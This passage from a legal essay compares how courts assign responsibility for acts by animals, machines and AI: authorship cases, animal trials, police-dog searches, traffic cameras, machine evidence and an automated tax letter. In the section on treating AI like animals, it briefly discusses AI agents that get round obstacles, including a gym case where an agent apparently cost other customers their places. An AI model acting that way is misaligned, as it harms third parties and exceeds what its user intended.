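The courts in these cases made almost no findings about whether monkeys and AI systems can make choices. In *Naruto*, the judges assumed that the macaque was the author, as PETA alleged. The UK Supreme Court proceeded on Thaler's account that DABUS had produced the inventions by itself. The Federal Circuit saw no need for an abstract inquiry into the nature of invention, and expressly did not decide whether an AI system can form beliefs.

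The main exception is a sentence in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*: "Machines lack minds and do not intend anything." The court wrote this while explaining the rule that joint authors must intend to combine their work. It cited no evidence about any machine, and the case did not depend on the point. Later in the opinion, the court considered Data, the *Star Trek* android, and described his intelligence as comparable to a human being's. It did not suggest that Data would be an author under the present Act, and it left such cases to Congress and the Copyright Office.

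In American law, a three-year-old who covers a sheet of paper with finger paint can be the author of the picture, although the child may have had no plan for it, while a macaque that deliberately posed for a camera could not be the author of the photograph. Comparing their mental abilities would not explain the difference. The rule on works made for hire can make a company the legal author of a picture that an employee painted, so a law that allowed machine authors would not prove that machines decide anything.

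### Who signs a mathematical proof

No statute prevents a mathematician from listing an AI model as an author of a paper, so mathematicians have had to argue about the reasons for the convention against it. The issue has quickly become pressing. Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* reports that the share of new papers acknowledging AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, when 6% credited it with a substantial research contribution.

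The Computational Complexity blog's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026) discusses a paper whose only listed author is a company, OpenAI. The paper concerns Paul Erdős's question of how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told the blog that the result was an achievement of the whole company, and that it would be wrong to single out the people who had prompted the model and checked the proof.

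Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues (2026) took a different position in the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which the International Mathematical Union endorsed and more than 4,400 people have signed. The Declaration states that credit and responsibility belong to human beings and "should not be given to automated systems". Only human authors are responsible for the correctness of a proof and its citations. Another reason the Declaration gives, unrelated to responsibility for errors, is that AI may obscure the collective human labour behind a result, including the published mathematics on which developers trained the models.

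This is a status test. In Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship*, Michael Harris, a mathematician in the group that wrote the Declaration, defends its position on authorship as a political statement rather than a deduction from some universal concept of the author. He was replying to mathematicians who had refused to sign because they would, in some circumstances, credit an AI system that had generated a valid proof.

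Most academic publishers bar AI authors for a different reason. As Computational Complexity notes, they follow the Committee on Publication Ethics, which holds that AI tools cannot take responsibility for a paper. Bjerre (2026), in *AI Does Not Necessarily Subtract From Human Authorship*, similarly describes the author as the person who can answer for a text, even if that person is not its only origin. The philosopher Neil Levy (2024) disagrees, maintaining in *AI Authorship* that authorship does not require responsibility. Ordinary practice gives him some support, since a mathematician who dies before publication remains an author, although someone else will have to correct any mistakes. Still, a coauthor or editor can usually make those corrections, whereas a paper signed only by an AI model would name nobody who can take responsibility for it.

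Because the paper is signed by OpenAI, readers know which company can answer for it, but not which people or models found the argument. If a paper listed only an AI model as its author, readers would know which model was involved, but no named person would answer for errors. The difficulty arises because a single list of names is used to show both who found the argument and who is responsible for the paper. A paper could state these separately, for example by saying that an AI model found the proof and that two named mathematicians checked it and will correct any errors.

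That would not satisfy everyone, because mathematicians also compete for jobs and prizes based on their discoveries. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), the Oxford mathematician András Juhász argues that the goal should be to enlarge public mathematical knowledge, whether people, AI or both make the discoveries. On his view, readers mainly need to know that the theorem is true and why. A hiring committee also needs to know what the candidate contributed. The Leiden Declaration already calls for a section in each paper disclosing the use of AI. That section could give the committee much of the information it needs without the model being named as an author.

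## Command and instinct: when an animal's act is its handler's

PETA wanted the law to recognise what a macaque had done so that the macaque could benefit. Far more often, an animal has caused harm and a court must decide who is responsible. The answers have varied over the centuries, and some have depended on whether the animal was following a command.

### The sow of Savigny

Late in 1457, a sow killed a five-year-old boy, Jehan Martin, at Savigny in Burgundy. According to *Pigs Might Try*, the authorities jailed the sow, her six piglets and their owner, Jehan Bailly, in December and tried them a month later. (The historian Sven Gins dates the trial to 10 January 1457, probably because French scribes often began the new year at Easter.) Two lawyers prosecuted, perhaps one defended the pigs, and at least nine witnesses testified. The judge found that Bailly should have watched his animals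 more carefully, but he held the pigs responsible for the death.

The sow died on a gallows, hanging by her hind legs. The piglets had blood on them, but nobody had proved that they took part. *Medieval Animal Trials* (2013) reports that the piglets went back to Bailly because of their youth and their mother's corrupting influence. E.P. Evans, who collected such cases in a 1906 book, instead gave the lack of proof as the reason. He also wrote that Bailly refused to answer for their future conduct, so they passed to the lady of the manor.

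Church courts dealt with pests that nobody owned. In 1587, according to The Public Domain Review's *Bugs and Beasts Before the Law*, weevils accused of damaging a vineyard were found to have a natural right to eat, and received a vineyard of their own.

Historians disagree about what these trials were for. Evans saw them as a primitive habit of punishing irrational creatures and objects. *Pigs Might Try* suggests that they gave country people an illusion of order in a frightening world. The fear was realistic. Popular Science's *In medieval France, murderous pigs faced trial and execution* mentions hundreds of records of pigs killing children. Gins treats the pig trials as examples of human exceptionalism, the belief that humans are separate from other animals and superior to them. The economist Peter Leeson proposes that the church trials were meant to strengthen belief in the Church's supernatural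 powers and so encourage people to pay their tithes.

Leeson's theory does not explain the Savigny trial, which took place in a secular court. The appeal to order does better, because it suggests why a community would pay for lawyers and witnesses when it could have just slaughtered the sow. But this explanation is hard to test, because trial records mainly cover charges, evidence and sentences.

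### Forfeiting the thing that killed

English law had a different procedure, the deodand, from the Latin for "to be given to God". When an animal or object caused a person's death, the coroner's jury identified and valued it. The Crown then took it, or more often its value in money, even if the owner was not at fault. In theory, the proceeds went to charitable purposes.

Juries had to decide exactly which thing had caused a death. The eighteenth-century judge William Blackstone wrote that if a man climbed the wheel of a stationary cart and died falling off, only the wheel was forfeit. If the cart was moving and ran him over, the cart and its load were forfeit too, because their weight had made the injury worse. Juries did not need to ask whether the cart, the horse or the driver had chosen anything, because they were deciding only what had caused the death.

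Railways made the deodand expensive. After a train ran into a landslip at Sonning in 1841, killing several passengers, the jury set a deodand of £1,000 on the engine and trucks. In 1846 Parliament abolished deodands and gave the families of people killed by someone's wrongful act a right to compensation. Families had no claim to the money from a deodand, but to get compensation under the new law they had to prove that a person was at fault.

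### What the keeper knew

A third, very old approach to injuries by animals depends on what the owner knew. In the Book of Exodus, an ox that gores someone to death is stoned, and its owner goes free. But an owner who ignored warnings that the ox had a habit of goring also faces death.

English judges used the same idea to award compensation. If someone kept a tame animal and knew that it was dangerous, they had to pay for the harm it did, even if they had not been careless in letting it escape. This is strict liability, meaning liability without proof of fault. The judges assumed that anyone who kept a lion or a bear knew the danger.

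Section 2 of the UK's Animals Act 1971 replaced these rules in England and Wales. The keeper of an animal from a dangerous species is liable for any damage it causes, subject to a few defences. For other animals, such as dogs and horses, the injured person must show three things:

1. The damage was of a kind that the animal was likely to cause unless restrained, or that was likely to be severe if the animal caused it.
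2. The likelihood or severity was due to characteristics that animals of the species do not normally have, or normally have only at particular times or in particular circumstances.
3. The keeper knew of those characteristics.

The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, considered the second condition in *Mirvahedy v. Henley* (2003). One night, something that was never identified frightened a group of horses in a Devon field. They broke through the fencing and ran to a main road, where one hit Mr Mirvahedy's car and seriously injured him. The trial judge found that the horses' owners, the Henleys, had not been careless about the fencing.

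The Henleys argued that bolting in terror is normal for a horse, so their horses had no unusual characteristic. But the judges ruled by three votes to two that the Henleys had to pay, because horses do not normally bolt except in particular circumstances, such as extreme fright, and the Henleys knew this.

The objection to this reading is that almost any dangerous behaviour is normal for a species in some circumstances, such as a cow charging to protect her calf, so the second condition excludes very little. That is a serious weakness if Parliament meant the condition to protect keepers of ordinary animals. On the other hand, Mr Mirvahedy was no more to blame than the Henleys, who had at least chosen to keep horses. The judges could decide who should pay without asking whether the horses had made a choice.

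### Dogs that jump into cars

American courts have asked that question more directly in cases about police searches. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches by the government. To search a car without a warrant or consent, police usually need probable cause, which means good grounds to believe it contains something illegal or evidence of a crime. Walking a trained dog around the outside of a lawfully stopped car does not count as a search. If a reliable dog gives its trained signal for drugs, called an alert, the police have probable cause. The difficulty arises when the dog enters the car before alerting.

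In the Tenth Circuit case *United States v. Stone* (1989), police in New Mexico suspected John Stone of carrying drugs, but a magistrate had refused them a warrant. When an officer stopped Stone again and asked to see an earlier speeding ticket, Stone opened his hatchback to get it. A police dog circled the car, jumped in through the hatchback and alerted to a bag holding about 33,000 tablets of methaqualone, a sedative. The handler testified that he had neither encouraged nor discouraged the jump. He had dropped the dog's leash and "let him go where his nose would take him".

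The court upheld Stone's conviction, holding that the dog's "instinctive actions" did not violate the Fourth Amendment. It stressed that police had not asked Stone to open the hatchback so that the dog could get in.

Later cases limited the rule. In *United States v. Winningham* (1998), the Tenth Circuit refused to apply it where officers had opened a van's door themselves and let the dog off its leash close to the opening. Criminal Legal News' *Colorado Supreme Court Announces Police Facilitating Drug-Detection Dog's Entry* describes a 2014 case in which a state trooper also facilitated the dog's entry, by leaving a car door open and stopping a passenger from closing it.

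The argument for the rule can be set out in four steps:

1. The Fourth Amendment restricts what the government does.
2. A dog's entry into a car is the government's act only if an officer commanded, encouraged or facilitated it.
3. This dog jumped in by instinct, and no officer did any of those things.
4. The government therefore did not enter the car, and the police may rely on what the dog smelled inside.

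### The case against the instinct rule

The Idaho Supreme Court gave the most thorough reply in *State v. Randall* (2021). A trooper took his dog, Bingo, to sniff the outside of Jacob Randall's rental car. Within three seconds Bingo leapt at the open driver's window and got stuck, and the trooper pushed him through to keep him from hurting himself or damaging the door. Police found about 65 pounds of marijuana. The lower court had accepted that the leap was instinctive.

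The Idaho judges doubted that instinct was the right word, since dogs have no innate desire to find narcotics. They also thought the rule was unnecessary if Bingo had smelled drugs before he jumped, because the trooper could have explained how he knew this from the dog's behaviour, and that would have given the police probable cause. If Bingo had not smelled anything yet, they thought the rule was wrong, because he had entered private property to look for drugs. The US Supreme Court had held in *United States v. Jones* (2012), which concerned a GPS tracker attached to a car, that the government carries out a search when it physically intrudes on property to obtain information.

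The court accepted that drug dogs, unlike GPS trackers, have volition. But the police train the dogs and decide where to use them, so it held the police wholly responsible when a dog enters a car as a result. It refused to treat dogs as highly trained tools when they behave lawfully and as "mere dogs" when they do not. This inconsistency is the strongest point against the rule, because the police rely on a dog's training to show that its alert is trustworthy and can hardly deny responsibility for the jump that led to it.

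The Idaho Supreme Court went further in *State v. Dorff* (2023). A dog called Nero stood with his front paws on the driver's door and window to sniff the seams, but never entered the car. The court held, three to two, that this was a search. It contrasted brushing against someone's purse in passing, which is harmless, with resting a hand on it without permission. It also cited Blackstone's rule that a man is answerable for his cattle's trespasses as well as his own.

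The two dissenters had different objections. Justice Moeller agreed that the police answer for what their dogs do, but thought that a brief touch on the outside of a car was too slight to be a search. Chief Justice Bevan defended the instinct rule. He argued that a dog's jump "cannot be imputed to its officer-handler when the dog acts without instruction", and that the majority had created strict liability in which the handler's intent no longer mattered.

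Bevan is right that the officer may not have chosen the jump, but the police made a relevant choice when they brought a dog trained to find drugs up to an open window. The objection therefore works against the second step of the instinct argument, which looks only at what the officer did to prompt or assist the jump. The objection would be weaker if a police dog, frightened by a firework, took refuge in a stranger's car. The police would have brought the dog to the scene, but nobody would be using it to search.

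The instinct rule also requires judges to interpret a dog's behaviour, which they are poorly placed to do. In the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals' *State v. Organ* (2025), a handler repeatedly told a dog named Jaks to "check here". Jaks put his nose through an open window three times and then alerted. The handler had never told him to put his nose inside, but the court noted that it could not know how Jaks understood the command. It held that whether police broke the law could not depend on a dog's state of mind. The state had argued both that Jaks acted on impulse and that dogs have their own agency, which is hard to reconcile because an entry made on impulse would be nobody's choice, including the dog's.

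*Barking Bad* (Murphy, 2025) also argues that courts should abandon the rule, but other courts still apply it. In the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Fellmy* (2026), an officer tapped a car's windowsill, and his dog jumped up, put her nose partly through the open window and alerted. The court accepted a finding that the dog jumped in response to the tap but leaned inside by instinct. It also pointed out that if touching the car made the sniff a search, the result could depend on the dog's height, since a taller dog might not need to put its paws on the door. That is a good argument against treating every touch as a search, but it does not show that the officer wasn't responsible for the dog's movements.

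The US Supreme Court has not settled the matter. In 2025 it declined to hear *Mumford v. Iowa*. The state's lawyers had defended what they called an "incidental nose poke" (Bird, Wessan and colleagues, 2025, *Brief in Opposition*). SCOTUSblog reported that one of the dissenting Iowa judges thought officers had facilitated the dog's lean into the window. In March 2026, Fellmy's lawyer asked the Court to take Fellmy's case. Rager (2026) argues in *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* that the dog was obeying a command and not her instincts.

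### Bites without a command

The lack of a command can also matter when a police dog bites someone. In *Brower v. County of Inyo* (1989), the US Supreme Court held that a constitutional seizure occurs only when police stop a person by means they intentionally apply. A federal appeals court relied on this in *Dunigan v. Noble* (2004), where a police dog bit a woman while officers were in her home to make an arrest. The court held that she had no claim for an unreasonable seizure because the handler had not intended the bite.

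The result can differ if the handler gave a general command. In *Vathekan v. Prince George's County* (1998), an officer sent a dog into a house to find and hold whoever was there, and it bit a resident who had been asleep. The appeals court treated this as a seizure. Although the officer had not known she was there, he had intended the dog to seize anyone it found.

A victim may still have a claim under ordinary dog-bite law, which does not always require intent. California makes a dog's owner liable for bites regardless of what the owner knew about the dog. Police agencies are exempt for certain kinds of police work, but the exemption does not cover bites to people uninvolved in the incident, whether or not an officer gave a command.

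### Treating AI systems like animals

Several writers have proposed applying the law on animals to machines. Enrique Schaerer, Richard Kelley and Monica Nicolescu suggested in 2009 that courts could treat robots like domestic animals when deciding who should pay for harm. Kate Darling argues more broadly in *The New Breed* (2021) that people's long experience with animals is a better guide to robots than comparing them with humans.

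The comparison works best for behaviour that is foreseeable in kind but unpredictable in detail. The Henleys could not have known when their horses would bolt or which car they would hit, but they knew that frightened horses run. Someone who uses an AI agent may know that it sometimes gets round obstacles, without knowing which obstacle or how. On the reading in *Mirvahedy*, it would not help the user to say that AI agents normally do this when blocked. However, the Animals Act covers only animals, and a lost place on a gym's waiting list would probably not count as damage under it anyway.

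A user can give an AI agent more detailed instructions than a handler can give an animal. A rider can tell a horse to stop, but cannot explain that it must not push in front of another horse. Andrew, the user in the gym case, could have told his AI agent not to affect other customers. Leaving out such a limit might be careless, but including it would be good evidence that the user did not choose the harm. The contrast between command and instinct is less useful for AI agents, because almost everything they do follows from some instruction, however loosely worded. An agent's act is therefore more like Jaks's response to "check here" than like a horse bolting.

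AI systems also have designers. Breeders and trainers influence an animal, but nobody designed the horse's tendency to panic, whereas a developer can test an AI model and retrain it. In this respect, police dogs are more like AI systems than horses are. The Idaho court could hold the police wholly responsible because they had trained and deployed the dogs. Different parties often train and deploy an AI agent, and the court's reasoning provides no way to divide responsibility among them.

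It is also unclear who would count as an AI agent's keeper. Under the Animals Act, the keeper is usually the person who owns or possesses the animal. The user of an AI agent may own or possess neither the model nor the computer it runs on, and the developer often knows far more about the model's dangerous tendencies. A rule based only on the user's knowledge could excuse the user without making the developer liable, even if the developer knew the risk.

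A dog's first bite gives its owner information mainly about that dog. Thousands of people can use copies of the same AI model, so an incident involving one copy may be a warning about all of them. An update can also remove a dangerous tendency from every copy overnight, or introduce one. A rule modelled on the keeper's knowledge would have to specify which version the keeper knew about, and whether a report of someone else's incident was enough to count as knowledge.

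## Accuser and witness: traffic cameras and measuring instruments

In the police dog cases, courts asked whether an officer was responsible for what an animal did. With traffic cameras, several people may handle the pictures before a driver is fined, and some of them may work for a private company. Florida's courts spent years deciding whether the police or the company was choosing whom to accuse.

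### Who issued the fine

A Florida law of 2010 lets cities use cameras to catch drivers who run red lights. A trained enforcement officer must issue the citation, which is the formal accusation, but an agent of the city may "review" the images first. Several cities gave that job to American Traffic Solutions (ATS), which also supplied the cameras and software. Judge Wallace, in *City of Oldsmar v. Trinh* (2016), described how the work was divided in one of them:

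| Step | Who or what performed it |
|---|---|
| Recording two photographs and a twelve-second video of a car passing a red light | ATS's equipment |
| Checking that the images showed one car with a visible number plate, and sorting them under the city's written rules | An ATS employee |
| Identifying the car's registered owner | The state's motor vehicle department |
| Viewing the images, deciding whether there was probable cause and clicking "accept" | A city enforcement officer |
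| Producing a notice and, if the owner did not respond, a citation with the officer's electronic signature | ATS's software |
| Posting the citation and sending a copy to the court | A printing contractor |

The first major ruling on this arrangement, *City of Hollywood v. Arem* (2014), concerned a similar programme in another city. After Eric Arem ignored a notice, ATS generated a citation. In April 2014 an appeals court sided with the city and treated the officer as the decision maker. Six months later, as *Florida Appeals Court Strikes Down Red Light Cameras* reported, the same three judges unanimously replaced that opinion with one in Arem's favour.

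Hollywood's contract gave ATS the "initial determination" of whether an image was good enough to prove a violation, and ATS did not pass on images that failed. The judges pointed out that this let the company choose which cases the officer saw. ATS also obtained the owner's details, created and sent the citation, and passed the data to the court. Partway through this process, the officer clicked a button, which the judges regarded as going along with the company's choice. They held, in a passage quoted by The Daily Signal, that only officers may "determine who gets prosecuted for a red light violation".

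The state's supreme court declined to review *Arem* in 2015, but took up the issue in *Jimenez v. State* (2018). Luis Torres Jimenez had turned right on red at a junction in Aventura where this was forbidden. He admitted the offence but challenged the way the city had caught him. ATS sorted about 8,000 images a month there, putting some 5,000 into a "working" database for the police and 3,000 into another that officers could open but did not check for violations.

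The Florida Supreme Court upheld the programme. It read "review" as allowing a company to examine images for any purpose short of deciding whether there was probable cause. Aventura had given ATS written guidelines, and ATS had to send doubtful cases to the police. An officer then judged the images as she would judge an offence seen from the roadside. The officers approved only 65 to 70 per cent of the images they reviewed, which the court accepted as proof that they were not approving images automatically. The court disapproved *Arem* to the extent that the two decisions conflicted.

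The guidelines determined how much ATS's employees had to decide for themselves. Aventura, for example, had to define where a junction begins, and it chose the painted stop line from four options ATS suggested. Oldsmar's rules required staff to reject videos of funeral processions and of drivers waved through by a flagman, and ATS trained them with the slogan "When in doubt, send it out". Employees still had to interpret some rules. Oldsmar's list of emergency vehicles covered police, fire and ambulance, and an ATS manager testified that she would also include a sheriff's car.

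Under this system, ATS could let a driver off in practice but could not accuse one. A judge in the lower court compared Jimenez to a speeding driver who complains that the police did not stop other speeders. This is a good answer to Jimenez, who had broken the law and whose images an officer had examined, but a weaker one to *Arem*, because anyone who decides which cases the police never consider has some say in who gets prosecuted. If ATS's staff had discarded pictures of their friends' cars, the officer reviewing the working database would not have known. Aventura guarded against this by having a police sergeant periodically check the company's reasons for setting images aside.

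Officers rejected about a third of the images, so ATS's selection clearly did not settle the outcome. If they had accepted every image, the approval rate would not have shown whether ATS's selection settled it. The officers might have been clicking without looking, or ATS might have sorted the images so well that a careful officer had nothing to reject.

The Florida law combines a status test with a mental-process test, since it requires a trained officer to weigh the evidence. Software can then produce the citation and add the signature. The court did not have to consider a fine that no official had looked at. Automated tax letters raise that problem more directly.

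### Hearsay and the right to confront a witness

After the ruling, a man interviewed by Hwang (2018) complained that a camera is a machine, whereas with a police officer "you can face your accuser". He was loosely referring to the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution, which gives criminal defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them. In *Crawford v. Washington* (2004), the US Supreme Court applied this right to "testimonial" statements, roughly those made to establish facts for a prosecution. The person who made such a statement must normally come to court and answer the defence's questions.

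The rule against hearsay is older and also covers civil cases. Hearsay is a statement made outside the trial that a party uses to prove what the statement asserts. Suppose a neighbour tells a police officer that a blue van hit a fence, and the officer repeats this in court to prove that the van was blue. Nobody can ask the neighbour how good her eyesight is, or whether she has a grudge against the van's owner. Courts exclude hearsay unless an exception applies.

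The Federal Rules of Evidence define a statement as something a person asserts. When a machine prints a number or marks a map, courts therefore have to decide whose assertion it is.

### A blood test, a map marker and a red light

In *United States v. Washington* (2007), the Fourth Circuit reviewed a driver's conviction for being under the influence of alcohol and the drug PCP. Laboratory technicians had run his blood through a gas chromatograph, an instrument that separates a sample into its chemical components. The laboratory's director interpreted the printouts at trial, but the technicians did not testify. The court held, by two votes to one, that this did not violate the driver's right to confront witnesses. It described the raw data as the statements "of the machines themselves, not their operators", and held that only a person's statement could be hearsay or trigger that right.

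The majority's best point was that questioning the technicians about the result would have achieved little, because all they knew about the drugs in the blood came from the printout. The dissenting judge attributed the results to the technicians because the instrument could not have produced them without their work. The majority is more convincing about what the instrument detected than about whose blood it was. A chromatograph cannot detect that a tube was mislabeled. The label is an assertion by the person who wrote it, who can be questioned about it.

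This distinction between people and instruments matters more now that the Supreme Court has tightened the rules on human analysts. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), it held that an expert may not tell the jury about an absent analyst's testimonial statements, even to explain the expert's own opinion. Judge Jesse Furman notes in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) that lower courts disagree about whether an expert may still rely on the absent analyst's report without disclosing it. Prosecutors can avoid these problems if the court treats the evidence as coming from the instrument.

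In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), the Ninth Circuit found that a computer program had made an assertion. Border agents had arrested a man for re-entering the United States illegally, but he said he had still been in Mexico at the time. One agent testified that she had recorded the coordinates of the arrest on a handheld GPS device. Prosecutors showed the jury a Google Earth satellite image with a digital tack at those coordinates, north of the border.

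The court held that the image made no assertion but that the tack did, because it showed where the coordinates were. If a person had placed the tack by hand, it would have been hearsay. To check whether someone had, the judges typed the coordinates into Google Earth themselves, and a tack appeared at the same spot. They concluded that the program had made the assertion, because the person typing the coordinates had no role in working out where the tack would go.

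This is a control test, but the court applied it rather quickly. Anyone who types different coordinates moves the tack predictably, whereas Jason Allen could not predictably change the details of his picture. But the person typing does not supply the relationship between the numbers and the ground. Google's programmers and mapmakers did that, although none of them asserted anything about this particular patch of desert. The result was probably harmless here, because the judges could check the tack and the defence could question the agent about the GPS reading.

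In *People v. Goldsmith* (2014), the California Supreme Court reached a similar conclusion about red-light cameras. The evidence against Carmen Goldsmith was a set of photographs and a short video, with a printed bar giving the date, time, place and how long the light had been red. A police investigator explained the system in court but had not seen the car go through the light. The court held that neither the images nor the printed data were hearsay, because under California's evidence law a machine cannot make a statement. It also rejected Goldsmith's claim that using the evidence violated the right to confront witnesses. The court relied in part on a state law that presumes printed computer data and images to be accurate until someone offers evidence that they are not.

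The Florida and California cases concern the same kind of camera but different stages of a prosecution. In Florida, the accusation had to come from an officer, and the parties disputed whether it did. In California, the investigator could explain the images, but nobody had to testify from memory about what the car had done.

### When nobody can answer questions

All three courts reasoned that without a person's statement there was no hearsay and no witness to confront. Furman adds a practical reason the hearsay rule is probably unsuitable for AI. The remedy for hearsay is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

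That is a good reason to look for another remedy, but it does not show that the danger is absent. A jury that has to trust a program's analysis of a DNA sample faces much the same problem as one that has to trust a neighbour's word about a van, because in both cases the reason for a mistake may be hidden. The status test applies strict rules to human statements and exempts machine output from them, even where the output is harder to check.

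Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, made this argument at length in "Machine Testimony" (2017). She thinks the problem arises when the jury has to believe a claim because a machine produced it. A printed email, for example, does not raise the problem, because it contains a person's statement and the computer only stores it. Roth does not propose applying the hearsay rule to machines, and agrees that an oath or a courtroom appearance would be pointless for them.

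Roth compares the weaknesses of such claims with those of human witnesses. People can design a machine to mislead, as Volkswagen did with software that made its diesel cars appear cleaner in emissions tests than they were on the road. A machine can also make mistakes because of faulty programming, poor data or careless operation. In a New York murder case, two programs produced precise-looking results from the same DNA evidence but differed on whether it implicated the defendant.

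Roth's remedies are meant to serve the purpose of cross-examination by other means. The defence might examine a program before the trial, run it on different inputs, see its earlier results and look for inconsistencies. Some evidence might need independent support before it could justify a conviction. Roth also argues that the right to confront witnesses should sometimes cover machines, because prosecutors could otherwise use them to make accusations that no person has to take responsibility for.

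Testing a program can be better than questioning a person. The defence cannot ask a neighbour to watch the accident again with a red van, but it can run a DNA program a hundred times on samples whose contents are known. However, few defendants in traffic cases could afford to test a camera, and developers may resist disclosing how their software works. Roth's approach is most useful for complex programs in serious cases. For a map marker, it may be enough for the judge to check the location online.

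### Proposed Rule 707

The committee that Furman chairs has tried to turn part of this concern into a rule for the federal courts. Rule 702 already requires an expert's testimony to rest on sufficient facts and reliable methods. It clearly applies when an expert relies on AI, but may not apply when a party offers AI output without an expert. The first draft of Rule 707, reproduced in UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*, extended the same requirements to "machine-generated evidence" that would count as expert testimony if it came from a person, but exempted "basic scientific instruments".

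The committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the draft for comment, with the Justice Department opposed, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Many commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. Roth, who testified at a hearing in January 2026, preferred "computer-generated conclusions", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a legal advocacy group, objected that the rule would encourage parties to offer unreliable AI evidence. Roth replied to such criticism that the law already lets parties offer AI evidence without an expert.

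The revised draft of May 2026 covers only "artificial intelligence". It would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but would allow other proof, such as convincing validation tests, in exceptional cases. A party would also have to give advance notice. The draft's commentary advises judges to usually exclude the evidence if nobody can explain how the system reached its result, unless an expert can show how developers trained the system and that it rarely makes mistakes. The commentary also suggests challenging AI output by showing that it contradicts earlier output, much as lawyers attack the credibility of an absent witness.

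The rule would probably have changed none of the three results described above. An expert testified in *Washington*. In *Lizarraga-Tirado*, the judges treated the tack's automatic placement as a fact they could verify for themselves, and the draft rule exempts such facts. *Goldsmith* was in a state court, where the federal rules do not apply. The rule targets newer kinds of evidence, such as a face match produced by an AI system.

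Rule 707 was still not in force in early December 2026. The committee had decided in May to consult technical experts before publishing the revised draft, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated then that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The committee's 15 October meeting in Boston opened with a panel on deepfakes, or convincing AI fabrications, according to Brinsa's *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (2026). Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the wider project on AI. A party can still try to introduce a facial recognition match through a witness who operated the system but doesn't know how it works.

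## What counts as a decision: tax letters, credit scores and job screening

Florida's law on red-light cameras required an officer to judge each case. Many other statutes let an official cancel a charge or impose a penalty but don't mention computers. If software produces the official letter, a court may have to settle whether anyone made a decision. An Australian court did so in 2018 by applying a mental-process test.

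### A letter that its sender had not read

Joseph Pintarich had filed four years of Australian tax returns late. By November 2014 he owed about A$1.16 million, of which roughly A$335,000 was interest. His accountant asked the tax office to cancel all the interest, and the request went to Ian Celantano, an officer in Hobart. After speaking to both men, Celantano entered some details into a template. The office's system then generated a letter dated 8 December and sent it before he had read it.

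According to the letter, the office would accept A$839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, a figure "inclusive of an estimated general interest charge". This was only slightly more than the tax alone. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on the last day. In May 2016 the tax office agreed to cancel only a very small part of the interest. Pintarich argued that the office had used its power to cancel the interest in 2014 and could not use it again.

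Celantano testified that he had not expected the sentence about interest and could not explain how it got there. He had also believed, wrongly, that he lacked the authority to cancel so much. His note of the conversation recorded that Pintarich should pay the tax while the office considered the interest.

In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), all three judges thought the letter naturally meant that the payment would clear the whole debt. But two of them, Moshinsky and Derrington, held that nobody had decided to cancel the interest, so Pintarich lost. Australia's highest court refused to hear a further appeal that October (Campbell, 2018, *Automated ATO ‘decision’ letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails*).

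### Testing the majority's premises

The majority's reasoning can be reduced to three premises:

1. A decision has two elements. Someone must reach a conclusion through a mental process, and an outward act must make that conclusion final.
2. The letter was an outward act, but no authorised person had reached a conclusion about the interest.
3. If nobody had decided to cancel the interest in 2014, the tax office was free to refuse in 2016.

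The judges took the first premise from *Semunigus* (1999), in which a refugee tribunal member had signed his decision and handed it to the registry shortly before the applicant's adviser sent in more arguments. The parties disputed whether the decision was already final. Nobody doubted that the member had reached a conclusion, so the court had no reason to consider whether there could be a decision without one. Justice Kerr, who dissented in *Pintarich*, accepted that the two elements are usually present, but not that they are required.

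Kerr relied partly on a case in which a Western Australian shire had granted one organisation a permit for a polo tournament on Cable Beach. A court held that the shire had thereby refused a rival that wanted the same beach on the same day, even if nobody had separately considered the refusal. The majority replied that those facts were unusual, and conceded that their general statement might not fit every issue. The polo case shows that an official need not think about every part of a decision. But it helps Pintarich less, because granting one permit made it impossible to grant the other, whereas giving someone time to pay tax does not imply cancelling the interest.

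Kerr's comparison with judges is harder to answer. A court order is still a decision even if it fails to express what the judge meant, and courts have a procedure for correcting such slips. It is not obvious why a similar slip in a tax letter should mean that no decision was made. The majority could reply that the judge had at least reached a conclusion on the dispute, but this does not help someone who has relied on the document and cannot see what its sender was thinking.

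The second premise is well supported, because the trial judge found that Celantano did not consider whether the legal conditions for cancelling interest were met. Kerr objected that the payment plan and the interest were intertwined, and that Celantano had applied his mind to both by choosing to postpone the question of interest. He compared the letter to one that an official dictates, a typist gets wrong and the official signs without checking. But postponing a question is different from answering it, so Kerr's case is stronger as an argument against the first premise.

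Both sides accepted the third premise at trial. On appeal, the judges asked whether contract or estoppel might bind the tax office to its letter even without a decision. Estoppel can stop someone from going back on a statement that another person has relied on. Kerr thought these arguments had potential, but all three judges held that Pintarich had raised them too late. The tax office could also have argued, but did not, that the letter was a decision with a legal error so serious that the office could disregard it and decide again.

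Kerr instead proposed that conduct should count as a decision if it falls within the agency's normal practices and the world at large would understand the outward act as a decision. A letter from the tax office about a request it was handling would pass this test, but a tax demand from a dog catcher would not. The test protects people who rely on official letters, but it sometimes holds an agency to a result that none of its staff wanted.

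The majority admitted that the outcome might seem unfair and leave people unsure whether to trust official letters. They thought such a mismatch would be rare and that an agency would usually need evidence to prove it. Kerr doubted that it would stay rare, because government departments already used automated systems to make decisions in bulk. The agency also has an advantage in producing evidence, because it knows what its staff were thinking and the recipient does not. If an agency automates a process completely, it can easily show that nobody reached a conclusion. Taken literally, the first premise would then mean that a program's refusal of a benefit was not a decision, and the applicant might have nothing to appeal against.

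### Penalties without an officer

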